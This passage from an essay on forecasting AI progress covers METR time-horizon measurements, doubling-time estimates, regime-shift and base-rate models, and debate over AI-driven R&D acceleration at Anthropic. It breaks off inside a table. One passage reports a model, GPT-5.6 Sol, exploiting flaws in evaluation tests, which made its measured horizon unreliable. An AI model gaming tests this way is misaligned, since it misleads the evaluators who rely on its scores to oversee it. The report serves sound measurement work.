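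The predicted shape of the error distribution was also consistent with the data. Farmer and Lafond simulated 10,000 artificial datasets to see how much the pooled errors would differ from a Student t by chance. With θ = 0.63, between 16% and 21% of the simulations differed more than the real data did, depending on the measure of distance, compared with about 1% or fewer with θ = 0.25. They found little evidence that the yearly shocks had heavy tails, and in their simulations heavy-tailed shocks mostly increased errors at short range. Progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though the bias was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

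These results are encouraging for trend extrapolation, but the error bands apply only to technologies that kept improving. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, which excluded nuclear power because its costs rose. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out. Anyone extending a trend in AI therefore has to add some chance that it stops.

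As a demonstration, they forecast solar module prices from 2013 using 33 yearly changes. The median forecast for 2030 was a fall of about 80%, with a 5% chance that the price would be higher than in 2013. Without the correction for autocorrelation, the same formula gives a 1.3% chance. The correction barely changes the median, but it roughly quadruples the estimated chance of a price increase.

Forecasts from different trends may share similar errors. The follow-up paper *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares this method with Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production instead of time. The two methods' errors nearly always had the same sign and were similar in size. If both methods give the same date, their agreement is weaker evidence for that date than it would be if their errors were independent.

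### How METR estimates a time horizon

AI researchers widely use the trend in METR's time horizon. METR first estimates how long each task in its collection takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled people to attempt the task and taking the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an AI model six times on each task, reviews suspicious runs for cheating, and fits a logistic curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the fitted chance of success is 50%.

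METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's chance of success can vary between tasks whose length equals its 50% time horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR calculates the error bar by bootstrapping, which means randomly resampling its tasks and runs many times and recalculating the horizon each time. METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the point estimate in METR's data file is 17.4 hours, and only 5 of the 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more. With so few tasks that the model is likely to fail, the data can't rule out a much longer horizon. METR itself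 labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Including more long tasks reduces the uncertainty. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, gave this as a reason not to take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

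Bootstrapping measures only the error from the choice of tasks and runs. Three other kinds of error have turned out to matter:

- **Cheating.** In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.
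- **Human times.** The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that allowing for random error in the human times widens the horizons' intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- **Mistakes in the analysis.** METR first reported about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6. It lowered this to about 12 after correcting an error in how it fitted the curve.

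### Estimates of the doubling time

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. If every human completion time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, which shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR might have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

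METR's March 2025 paper, later published as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates vary with the tasks and period used. Brackets show METR's 95% intervals where it reports them.

| Task collection | Models since 2019 | Models since 2023 | Models since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 196 days (162–223) | 165 days (129–211) | 109 days |
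| Version 1.1, January 2026 | 197 days | 131 days (107–161) | 89 days |
| Version 1.1, as of October 2026 | | 129 days (104–158) | |

The second row's figure for models since 2019 uses the original task collection for the oldest models, which METR did not re-test. Version 1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR's horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR changed both its tasks and its testing software, and it re-tested fewer models, but it attributes the changes in the horizons mainly to the new tasks and random noise in the runs. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two collections measure slightly different trends.

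METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about one work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months (110 days).

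All these estimates treat each doubling as an equal step. Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using a flexible curve to relate human time to difficulty for AI across 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and beyond that it rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend since 2023 starts with GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes, so it includes that easy stretch and may overstate how quickly later doublings will come. The easy stretch may also partly explain the fast doubling since 2024, or progress may have sped up.

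### Seven doublings to a work-year

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will have a 50% time horizon of 2,000 hours, about one work-year. Starting from 16 hours at the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, this requires log₂(2,000/16) = 7.0 doublings. At 129 days each, they take about 30 months, which gives a date around September 2028. If the forecaster instead starts from a 40-hour week in November 2026 and uses a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon must double 5.6 times, which gives July 2028.

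The close agreement between these dates is weak evidence that they are accurate, because both calculations rely on METR's trend and assume the same target. The table shows the first calculation with one input varied at a time. The range of targets in the table, from one work-month to twelve work-years, is an assumption for illustration.

| What varies | Range | Doublings needed | Months from April 2026 |
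|---|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 55 to 8.5 hours | 5.2 to 7.9 | 22 to 33 |
| Doubling time, METR's interval since 2023 | 104 to 158 days | 7.0 | 24 to 36 |
| Doubling time, choice of period | 89 to 196 days | 7.0 | 20 to 45 |
| Target horizon | 167 to 24,000 hours | 3.4 to 10.6 | 14 to 45 |

A sixfold range for the starting horizon moves the date by only 11 months, because sixfold is less than three doublings. The choice of which years of data to use moves the date about twice as far, and METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 does not account for that choice.

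These can be combined by treating the first row as a 95% interval and the last two as 80% intervals, and assuming that the starting horizon, target horizon and doubling time are independent and log-normal. The resulting 80% interval for the date is about 13 to 52 months, with a median of 29. If the forecaster knew that the target was 2,000 hours, the interval would narrow to about 20 to 45 months. Knowing the starting horizon exactly would hardly narrow it. Longer tasks would improve METR's measurements, but they would narrow this forecast little unless they also showed how long a horizon is enough.

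However, errors in the starting horizon and the doubling time are correlated. If METR overestimates its newest model, the starting point is too high and the trend too steep, and both errors make the forecast date too early. In the random-walk method with m years of data, overestimating the last value by one doubling makes the forecast τ years ahead too high by 1 + τ/m doublings, or about 1.8 doublings for a forecast 2.5 years ahead based on three years of data. A regression through many models reduces this problem. It also suits the time horizon better if most of the scatter comes from measurement error, since an error in measuring one model does not carry over to the next.

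The combined interval also omits future shocks, such as a breakthrough or a shortage of chips. METR's record since 2023 is too short to estimate K from yearly changes, so a forecaster has to take a value from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more volatile, and their fitted relationship implies a K of about 0.8 for a quantity that doubles every 129 days. The formula then gives a standard deviation of 0.8 × √(2.5 + 2.5²/3) = 1.7 after two and a half years, which is about 2.5 doublings, or ten months of progress. This figure already includes error in the estimated drift, so adding it in full to the ranges in the table would count that error twice. It is also rough, because even DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their data, improved less than half as fast as the time horizon, and because their alternative straight-line fit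 implies a K nearly twice as large.

The target is uncertain partly because METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they require little background knowledge. The target also depends on the success rate chosen. At 80% success, Mythos Preview's horizon was only about 3.1 hours, so reaching 2,000 hours takes 9.3 doublings, or about 40 months at the same rate of growth.

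Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is larger still. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as those Google found in its. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which would add another 21 months. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since the comparison does not use horizons that METR measured directly. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If that continues, adding five doublings will not correct the forecast enough, because the doubling time is also wrong for real work.

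## Allowing for a change in the trend

METR's estimates of the doubling time range from 89 days for models since 2024 to 197 days for models since 2019. A forecaster who uses the shortest figure assumes that the trend changed around 2024 and won't soon change again. Econometricians use the terms "regime shift" and "structural break" for a lasting change in the process behind a trend. In the random walk with drift, such a change is a new value for the drift μ, the shock size K, or both.

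### One fast model and four explanations

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic has its own version, AECI. On AECI, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of normal progress in two months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the forecasting writer Benjamin Todd considers four explanations: a fluke, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that make each further gain easier, and AI speeding up Anthropic's own researchers.

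These correspond to four statistical patterns, which affect a forecast very differently. Suppose a milestone would have arrived 24 months after Mythos Preview's release if progress had stayed on the old trend.

| Pattern | What changes | Months left |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | Nothing lasting | 24 |
| Large permanent shock | The level, once | 20 |
| Regime shift to three times the old rate | The rate | about 7 |
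| Superexponential growth | The rate, with every doubling | under 20, depending on the curve |

A heavy-tailed distribution of shocks occasionally produces a huge jump but leaves expected growth afterwards unchanged, whereas a change in drift adds to the forecast error every year. Todd thought a fluke or a one-off increase in compute most plausible, but could not rule out any of the four explanations.

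With so little data, the estimated size of a break depends heavily on when the break is assumed to start. In Anthropic's fits, the new rate was 1.86 times the old one if the new trend started with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it started with Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later.

Growth is superexponential when the growth rate itself keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the earlier example, seven doublings at a constant 129 days each take 30 months. If the first takes 129 days and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, they take 22 months, and if each is 10% longer, 40 months. In the accelerating case, even infinitely many doublings would take only 129/0.1 = 1,290 days, or 42 months. No real quantity can follow such a curve to its end, so the forecaster also has to say where it stops applying.

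Unlike a regime shift, a superexponential curve follows one rule throughout, so past data should already show the doubling time shrinking. Todd reports a common argument that time horizons will follow such a curve because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A reader replied that junior software developers who manage multi-week tasks well are not automatically as good as senior ones at projects lasting years. The reply is a good reason to doubt that acceleration is inevitable, though it doesn't show that AI must improve as people do.

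### Why a stable past gives narrow bands

Suppose a capability must double 12 more times. It has doubled three times a year for ten years, with yearly shocks of half a doubling (K = 0.5). The random-walk formula gives a wait of four years and an 80% interval of about 3.5 to 4.5 years.

Now suppose there is also a slow regime, with one doubling a year. Each year, including the first, there is a 10% chance that the slow regime begins if it hasn't already, and once it begins it is permanent.

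| Slow regime starts in | Probability | Wait, ignoring yearly shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Year 5 or later, or never | 66% | 4 years |
| Year 4 | 7% | 6 years |
| Year 3 | 8% | 8 years |
| Year 2 | 9% | 10 years |
| Year 1 | 10% | 12 years |

The median is still four years, but the 90th percentile rises from 4.5 years to about 10. If the slow regime had a 20% chance of ending each year, the 90th percentile would be about 8 years.

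The variance of a forecast is the average variance within each regime plus the variance between the mean forecasts for each regime. Data from a single regime can only be used to estimate the variance within it. Ten years without a break also don't show that breaks are rare, because if the chance of a break is 10% each year, a ten-year run without one happens 35% of the time.

### Hamilton's switching model

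The standard way to formalize this is the Markov-switching model, which James Hamilton (1989) introduced in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series and the Business Cycle*. In its simplest form, growth in period t is

g_t = μ(s_t) + n_t

where s_t is the regime, which nobody observes directly, and n_t is a normal shock. The regime follows a Markov chain, meaning that the chance of each regime next period depends only on the current one. Hamilton also let the shocks carry over between quarters.

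Each period, a forecaster updates the probability of each regime in two steps. The first applies the transition probabilities to last period's beliefs. The second uses Bayes' rule to adjust the result for how likely the new observation is under each regime. Someone who was sure last year that AI was in the fast regime above would start this year with a 10% chance of the slow one. Suppose the year then brings 1.8 doublings. That is 2.4 standard deviations below the fast regime's average and 1.6 above the slow one's, which makes it about five times as likely under the slow regime. The probability of the slow regime rises from 10% to 36%, so an outlier in the fast regime is still the more likely explanation. A second year with the same result raises the probability of the slow regime to 78%.

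The forecaster chooses the averages, shock size and transition probabilities that make the whole record most likely. To forecast, they project the current regime probabilities forward and mix the resulting distributions. Using quarterly US output data from 1951 to 1984, Hamilton estimated that output grew about 1.2% a quarter in expansions and shrank about 0.4% a quarter in recessions. Each quarter, an expansion had a 90% chance of continuing and a recession had a 75% chance, which implies average lengths of about ten and four quarters.

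Hamilton could estimate these numbers because the US economy had entered and left recession several times. AI's measured trend has changed perhaps once or twice, and its next regime may be unlike any so far.

### Drawing future breaks from past ones

Hashem Pesaran, Davide Pettenuzzo and Allan Timmermann (2006) addressed this problem in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*. In their method, the series never has to return to an old regime:

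1. Divide the past into regimes, each with its own average, persistence and volatility, and estimate when the breaks happened.
2. Treat each regime's parameters as draws from one common distribution, and estimate the centre and spread of that distribution. Estimate the chance of a break from how long past regimes lasted.
3. Simulate the future one period at a time. If a break occurs in the simulation, draw new parameters from the common distribution.
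4. Repeat many times, varying every estimated quantity within its own uncertainty.

They applied the method to US Treasury bill rates, and its out-of-sample forecasts beat those of a range of alternatives.

With few past regimes, the common distribution is very wide. Suppose a technology has had three regimes, with rates of one, two and four doublings a year. On a log scale these rates are evenly spaced, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of two. If the next regime's rate comes from the same log-normal distribution, a Student t forecast based on the three cases gives an 80% interval of 0.4 to 9 doublings a year. Its median is two, half the current rate, because the method gives the latest regime the same weight as the other two. A forecaster who thinks each acceleration made the next one possible should centre the distribution on a higher rate, but not make it much narrower.

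### Which breaks do the most damage

Michael Clements and David Hendry studied why economic forecasts fail, notably in *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series* (1999). They concluded that most serious failures come from shifts in the long-run mean or trend to which a model's forecasts return, and that other changes usually do less harm.

A simple model shows why. Suppose growth returns halfway to its long-run average each year:

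g_t = μ + 0.5 × (g_(t−1) − μ) + n_t

Suppose μ falls from three doublings a year to one, but the forecaster keeps using three. Once actual growth has settled at one, the forecaster predicts 2 for next year, 2.5 for the year after and 2.75 for the third. Growth stays at one, so all three forecasts are too high, and the error grows with each year ahead. If instead μ stays at three and the 0.5 changes to 0.9, forecasts made when growth is at its average are still right on average, but their error bands are too narrow.

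One remedy is to forecast from the latest growth rate instead of the estimated long-run average. This adapts quickly after a break in the trend, but it also treats every outlier as a new trend. METR's 89-day doubling time has the same strength and weakness relative to its 197-day estimate. Averaging the two would give a date between the ones they imply, but a forecaster who is unsure whether the faster trend will last needs a distribution that includes both dates.

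### A slowdown after about 2030

The best-known argument for a slower regime is that AI companies cannot keep increasing their inputs at recent rates for much longer. Todd set out a version of it in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025). It has four premises:

1. Steady progress has required exponential growth in computing power and research staff.
2. Neither can keep growing at recent rates after about 2030.
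3. Nothing else will make up for the loss.
4. The chance of reaching the milestone in a given year is roughly proportional to the progress made that year.

The hazard rate therefore falls if the milestone has not arrived by about 2030. Under the fourth premise, the hazard per year is λ × v, where λ is the hazard per doubling of capability and v is the number of doublings a year. If v falls to a quarter of its value and λ stays the same, the hazard per year also falls to a quarter.

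Suppose the hazard is 20% a year from the start of 2027, and falls to 5% at the end of 2030 if there is a slowdown.

| Assumption | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | mid-2027 | mid-2030 | mid-2038 |
| Even chance of a slowdown | mid-2027 | mid-2030 | about 2048 |
| Certain slowdown | mid-2027 | mid-2030 | early 2061 |

The slowdown hardly affects the first half of the distribution, but it makes the 90th percentile more than two decades later. At the end of 2030, the density drops from 9% a year to about 2%, which leaves most of the probability in an early cluster and the rest in a long tail. In reality, the change would probably be gradual and its date uncertain, which would smooth the drop without removing the tail.

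The first premise has some theoretical support. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that each new improvement takes more work to find than the last, so constant progress has needed ever more researchers and compute. The evidence for the size of the effect is weaker. Compute, staff and capability have all grown together, so we can't tell from the record how much progress would slow if growth in compute and staff slowed but nothing else changed.

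The arithmetic supports the second premise eventually, but it doesn't establish 2030 as the date. Spending of $500 billion a year that grows by 70% annually passes $7 trillion after five years, or about 6% of the world's current output. Investors might accept that if revenue grew as fast. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But he adds that growth may slow now that Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI, and that there isn't enough compute to sustain Anthropic's recent pace. Rental prices for chips had risen 30% in four months after years of decline, which is what one would expect if supply were already short.

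The third premise is the weakest, because AI may replace the missing researchers. If it can do so before 2030, a limit on human staff will no longer matter much, though a limit on compute for experiments still will. The fourth premise can also fail, because the hazard per doubling may rise as AI gets close to the milestone. If the hazard quadrupled after 2030, it would cancel the slowdown in the table. The argument justifies putting a good deal of probability on a slower regime, but treating that regime as certain requires strong claims about both money and automation.

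### Deliberate slowdowns

Governments or companies could also slow AI deliberately, a possibility that Lifland and colleagues leave out of their forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. Their forecast is therefore conditional on no deliberate slowdown. That suits a government deciding whether to intervene, which needs to know what would happen if it didn't, but someone choosing a career or writing a five-year research plan needs an unconditional forecast, which includes the chance of a slowdown.

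Converting a forecast of when SAR will be feasible into a forecast of when it will arrive takes more than a single probability of slowdown, because governments are more likely to act if AI is advancing quickly. Suppose SAR has a 60% chance of being feasible by the end of 2027, and the chance of a slowdown that would prevent its arrival by then is 30% if it is feasible and 5% if it isn't, an average of 20%. Applying the average to every case gives a 60% × 80% = 48% chance of arrival by then. The correct answer is 60% × 70% = 42%, because the slowdown happens mostly in cases where SAR would otherwise arrive early.

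The length of the slowdown determines where the lost probability goes. A two-year pause moves it to about 2030, while a treaty that lasts for decades moves it far into the late tail. Progress after a pause might also be faster than before, because chips and untested ideas would have accumulated. A switching model can include all of this, with one probability that the pause starts and another that it ends, but there is no record of past AI pauses to estimate either from.

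### METR's estimate of a faster regime

The best evidence for a faster trend is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

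Their public case rests mainly on AECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

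Data from unreleased models partly answer the question Todd left open. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), explains that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. The newer internal models are too far above the old trend for that, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. This is evidence that the rate changed, at least for one company over one year.

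It is less clear how much outsiders should trust the estimate. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw it remained uncertain. The benchmarks are also close to saturation, and they measure tasks with clear answers rather than ordinary work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks too.

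For a milestone that is 24 months away at the old rate, METR's range implies a wait of 8 to 18 months, and doubling the rate implies 12 months. These figures assume the new rate lasts, which depends on what caused the speedup.

### What caused the acceleration

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had contributed to the change in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. On a log scale, 80% of a doubling in speed is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use for AI's contribution. Even the AI Futures Model had not predicted so large a contribution this early.

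Cotra worked out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled overall progress:

1. Capability grows through training compute and through better algorithms. If algorithms had supplied between half and two-thirds of past progress, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times, because both METR's estimate and AI's share of it are uncertain.
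2. Better algorithms need both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute stays on trend, the effective speed of labour must rise by the square, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required speed-up is higher, perhaps 10 times.

The result is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported for themselves in October. Ryan Greenblatt calls this quantity serial labour acceleration. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold acceleration as one worth as much to the company as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, in every activity, without AI.

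The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later changed position. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not experimental compute. If researchers get faster, a sensible company gives them more compute to test their ideas. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would multiply overall progress by 1.24, even if AI's help stayed the same.

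The follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), makes the same point with a formula, again from Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplies labour by K and the company multiplies experimental compute by K, progress is also multiplied by K, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a log scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by this share leaves AI directly responsible for 44%.

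This split depends on how much compute Anthropic added. If compute rose by only the square root of K, labour's share of the combined effect would be 71% and AI's share of the whole acceleration 57%. Anthropic might have added less because chips were scarce or because it needed them to serve customers. One can also defend METR's 80% as a statement about causes, since the extra experiments may have been worth running only because AI had made them easy to set up. A forecaster still needs to separate the effects of labour and compute, because a company can't keep increasing experimental compute above trend without taking it from something else or spending much more.

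Tadepalli's other main objection is to the self-reports behind the 12-fold figure, which come from informal Slack polls that staff answered with emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticized another Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Tadepalli tests such answers by asking how much experimental compute a company would give up to keep its AI. Under the formula above, losing a fraction x of that compute is as bad as slowing labour by a factor of (1 − x)^(−0.45/0.55). If AI made labour seven times faster, a figure Tadepalli used in an earlier analysis, Anthropic would be willing to lose 91% of its experimental compute before it gave up frontier AI.

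OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute to use current models instead of GPT-5.2, which implies an acceleration of only 1.3-fold. Tadepalli calculates that this would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%, and expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. The comparison is imperfect because it concerns another company and omits whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. But asking about compute is better than asking people for a multiple, and 1.3 is so far below 12 that the close match with Cotra's estimate looks much less convincing.

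Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind. Its latest models have caught up on public benchmarks, even though its reported research automation looks closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. This is weaker evidence because, as Tadepalli concedes, DeepMind's internal models may still be behind.

The dispute has a limited effect on a short forecast. Suppose METR is right about the doubling but everything except AI's direct contribution soon fades. The milestone that was 24 months away at the old rate would then take 14 months if AI's share is 80% and 18 months if it is 44%. Lifland and colleagues also reached an early date without assuming any further acceleration, since extending recent progress in research taste in a straight line gave SAR in July or September 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that AI is accelerating research but still puts the chance of SAR in 2027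 slightly below 50%.

The disagreement is larger for milestones after SAR. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028, assuming that faster AI research quickly leads to expertise in everything else. Tadepalli replies that METR measured only progress towards automating AI research. People who expect a long gap between SAR and TED-AI usually do so because other fields need data that labs can't generate themselves, and faster work at Anthropic doesn't bear on that. A forecaster can therefore move SAR much earlier in response to METR's estimate while keeping a long late tail on TED-AI.

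## Base rates when there are few comparable cases

Recent AI trends point to early dates, so a long late tail needs other evidence to support it. One source is the record of other ambitious efforts, including how many succeeded, how long they took and how badly they overran. Forecasters call a set of past cases like this a reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within it is that outcome's base rate.

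### One event, many classes

Every event belongs to many classes. Suppose someone asks whether a new computer system for a nuclear power plant will go over budget. Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild* reports that about 41% of IT projects in one large dataset went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear power projects. The system belongs to both classes, and the data don't show which figure to use.

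Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that adopting a different interpretation of probability does not avoid the reference-class problem. According to Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. The arrival of human-level AI is a single case, so by this argument the tools cannot solve the problem for forecasts of when it will happen.

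A reference class is thin if it contains few cases, and poor if its cases differ from the one at hand in ways that matter. The error from thinness is easy to calculate. If an event has happened twice in a long record, the 80% interval for its true rate runs from about 0.27 to 2.7 times the observed rate. With 20 occurrences, it runs from 0.73 to 1.35 times. Extra cases don't reduce the error from using a poor class, and forecasters who broaden a thin class to get more cases usually make it poorer.

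In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) proposes reserving the term "reference class" for large samples of closely similar cases and calling anything looser an analogy. By that standard, AI forecasters have only analogies. He was answering someone who thought that base rates were the only way to study artificial general intelligence (AGI) takeoff because nobody had ever seen one. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards because base rates would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to count.

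### Laplace's rule of succession

One can also get a base rate from AI's own record of failure. Suppose each year of research has the same unknown chance p of producing AGI, and that at the start every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). The chance that the next year fails too, given n failures so far, is the ratio of two such averages:

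[1/(n + 2)] / [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

After n years without success, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success next year. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m years also pass without success.

AI research is usually dated from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 there have been 70 years without AGI, each counted as a failure. The rule gives a 1/72 chance of AGI in the next year and a 1 − 71/81 = 12% chance by 2036. The chance by 2036 is 27% if one counts from 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and 4% if one counts from 1800, around the industrial revolution.

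The answer also depends on what counts as a trial, though for calendar time the dependence fades as failures accumulate:

| Length of one trial | Chance of AGI within ten years, as of 1956 | Chance by 2036, after failure up to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 83% | 12.2% |
| One year | 91% | 12.3% |
| One month | 99% | 12.5% |

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, propose a correction that removes this dependence. If an event has not happened in n years, the corrected rule gives it a chance of m/(n + m) of happening in the next m years, so the median further wait equals the wait so far.

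The 1956 column shows a worse problem. Nobody should have been 91% confident that a new field would reach its most ambitious goal within a decade. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* traces such overestimates to the 50% chance of success that the rule gives the first trial. The same optimism makes later failure look like far stronger evidence that AGI is impossible than it really is. Someone who in 1956 had put 20% on AGI being impossible, and applied Laplace's rule to the rest, would now have to put 95% on AGI being impossible.

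### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) replaced the 50% with an estimate based on other technologies. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned only how much effort had gone into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

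His method has four inputs. The start date and the definition of a trial are the same as before. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success on the first trial. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how fast the forecaster loses hope. It is as if the forecaster had already seen v successes in vN trials before the record began. After n real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

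v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and the number of virtual successes, v, is 1. If N = 100, 50 failures cut the chance of success per trial from 1/100 to 1/150 when v = 1, to 1/600 when v = 0.1, and to 1/105 when v = 10. Davidson preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1 because he thought the updates were too large at 0.1 and too small at 10.

The number of virtual successes, v, also sets the weight of the late tail. For large n, the chance of no success in n trials falls as the power law n^(−v). With one virtual success, the median number of trials is N − 1 and the mean is infinite.

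Davidson used four reference classes to choose N, taking a trial to be one year:

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten attempts, with less than half a success expected in a decade | Below 1/100 |
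| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two cases | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures solved each year | About 1/170 |

The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considered them the least informative because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. The class of transformative technologies has few cases. The 11 successes are a biased sample because fields that failed are harder to find. Davidson called all four arguments weak and settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

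Davidson then allowed for how fast research was growing. In one version, each 1% increase in total researcher-years is a trial. He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for US research, would get the same forecast as before. AI research had been growing at about 11% a year, so each calendar year counts as roughly 2.5 typical years. In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. He converted compute into research by assuming that one doubling of researcher-years was equivalent to about five doublings of compute, partly because better algorithms had cut the compute needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years.

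These were his estimates, as of 2020, of the chance of AGI by 2036:

| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
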